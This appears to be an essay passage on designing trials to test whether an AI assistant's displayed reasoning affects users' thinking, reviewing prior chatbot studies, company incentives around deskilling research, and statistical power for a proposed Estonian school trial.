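Researchers have already run trials that randomly assign people to use a chatbot for weeks. In the largest of these trials, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers varied the conversation topic and whether people typed or spoke. They measured psychosocial outcomes but not how well people reasoned.

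The trial tested three versions of the chatbot with about 327 people each, enough to detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. That is 11 times the average gain that a study of the display would need to detect. Participants also had to use the chatbot every day. The title of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which describes a trial with the same kind of daily conversations, suggests that people may get more from something they choose than from something they have to do. A study of the display should therefore leave users free to ignore it.

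*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has several design features worth copying. The comparison group played word games every day, so both groups had something to do, and the researchers surveyed participants again four weeks after the study ended. They also waited until the final interview to ask whether they could collect participants' chatbot conversations, because people who expect someone to read their chats may behave differently.

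The trial closest to the subject is *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025). Over four weeks, people did eight sessions of tasks such as puzzles, reading and brainstorming, with some people using ChatGPT and others using no AI. Before and after, everyone took the same parts of a standard intelligence test without help. Nobody dropped out, and the trial found no change in cognitive ability. But the sessions lasted 30 to 60 minutes each, or eight hours at most in total, and intelligence tests are designed to measure something stable, so a large change in scores would have been surprising. Some people may also have remembered parts of the test from the first time.

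This is the comparison with no AI, on a small scale. None of the four trials varied whether the assistant showed its reasoning.

### Who could run it

Only an AI company can change how reasoning is displayed on millions of accounts and see which users opened it, but the company also has a stake in the answer. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of leading developers from 2022 to 2025 and found that they rarely mention deskilling, the loss of skills through reliance on AI. At the main AI conferences in 2025, ten of about 18,000 papers dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. Keyword searches miss some relevant papers, but the imbalance is large. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies have no apparent economic incentive to address the problem, since the remedy may be for people to use the product less.

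Companies have slightly more incentive to study how displaying reasoning affects users than to study the effects of AI use in general. A company that found a benefit could advertise it, and one that found none would lose nothing by keeping the display for other reasons. But companies have good reason to avoid comparing their users' reasoning with that of people who use AI less.

OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* introduces a set of measures developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford group, arguing that most research relies on narrow signals such as test scores. The measures cover persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026). Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that students gained from ChatGPT's study mode in microeconomics but not in neuroscience,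 and argues that it is suspicious for a company to need a new measure to show that its product works. Test scores are narrow, as OpenAI argues, but they are much harder to inflate than a measure of motivation, so a study should report both and base its conclusion on a test taken without AI.

Estonia is the most promising place for such a study. Its national programme gives schools access to ChatGPT Edu, which reaches over 20,000 students, according to OpenAI's *The next phase of education for countries*. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a large randomised trial that the University of Tartu is working on with Stanford and OpenAI, which combines students' chat logs with standardised measures. A trial of the whole app would measure the effect of having an assistant. To measure the effect of showing its reasoning, the researchers would also have to vary whether students see that reasoning.

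Even a trial with 20,000 students could miss a real effect. If half of them had the display and all of them took the test, the trial could detect an average difference of 0.04 standard deviations. If only a tenth of the students with the display read the reasoning, those readers would have to gain an average of 0.4 standard deviations for the trial to detect the effect, which is more than most instruction achieves. If teachers asked whole classes to read the reasoning and half of the students with the display did, an average gain of 0.08 among readers would be enough. But that trial would measure the effect of teaching with displayed reasoning, and most of a company's users have no teacher.

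For those users, the company could assign the displays and give the logs to a university, which would write the questions, keep them secret and publish its analysis plan before anyone sees a result. The company should also agree in advance that the university can publish whatever it finds.
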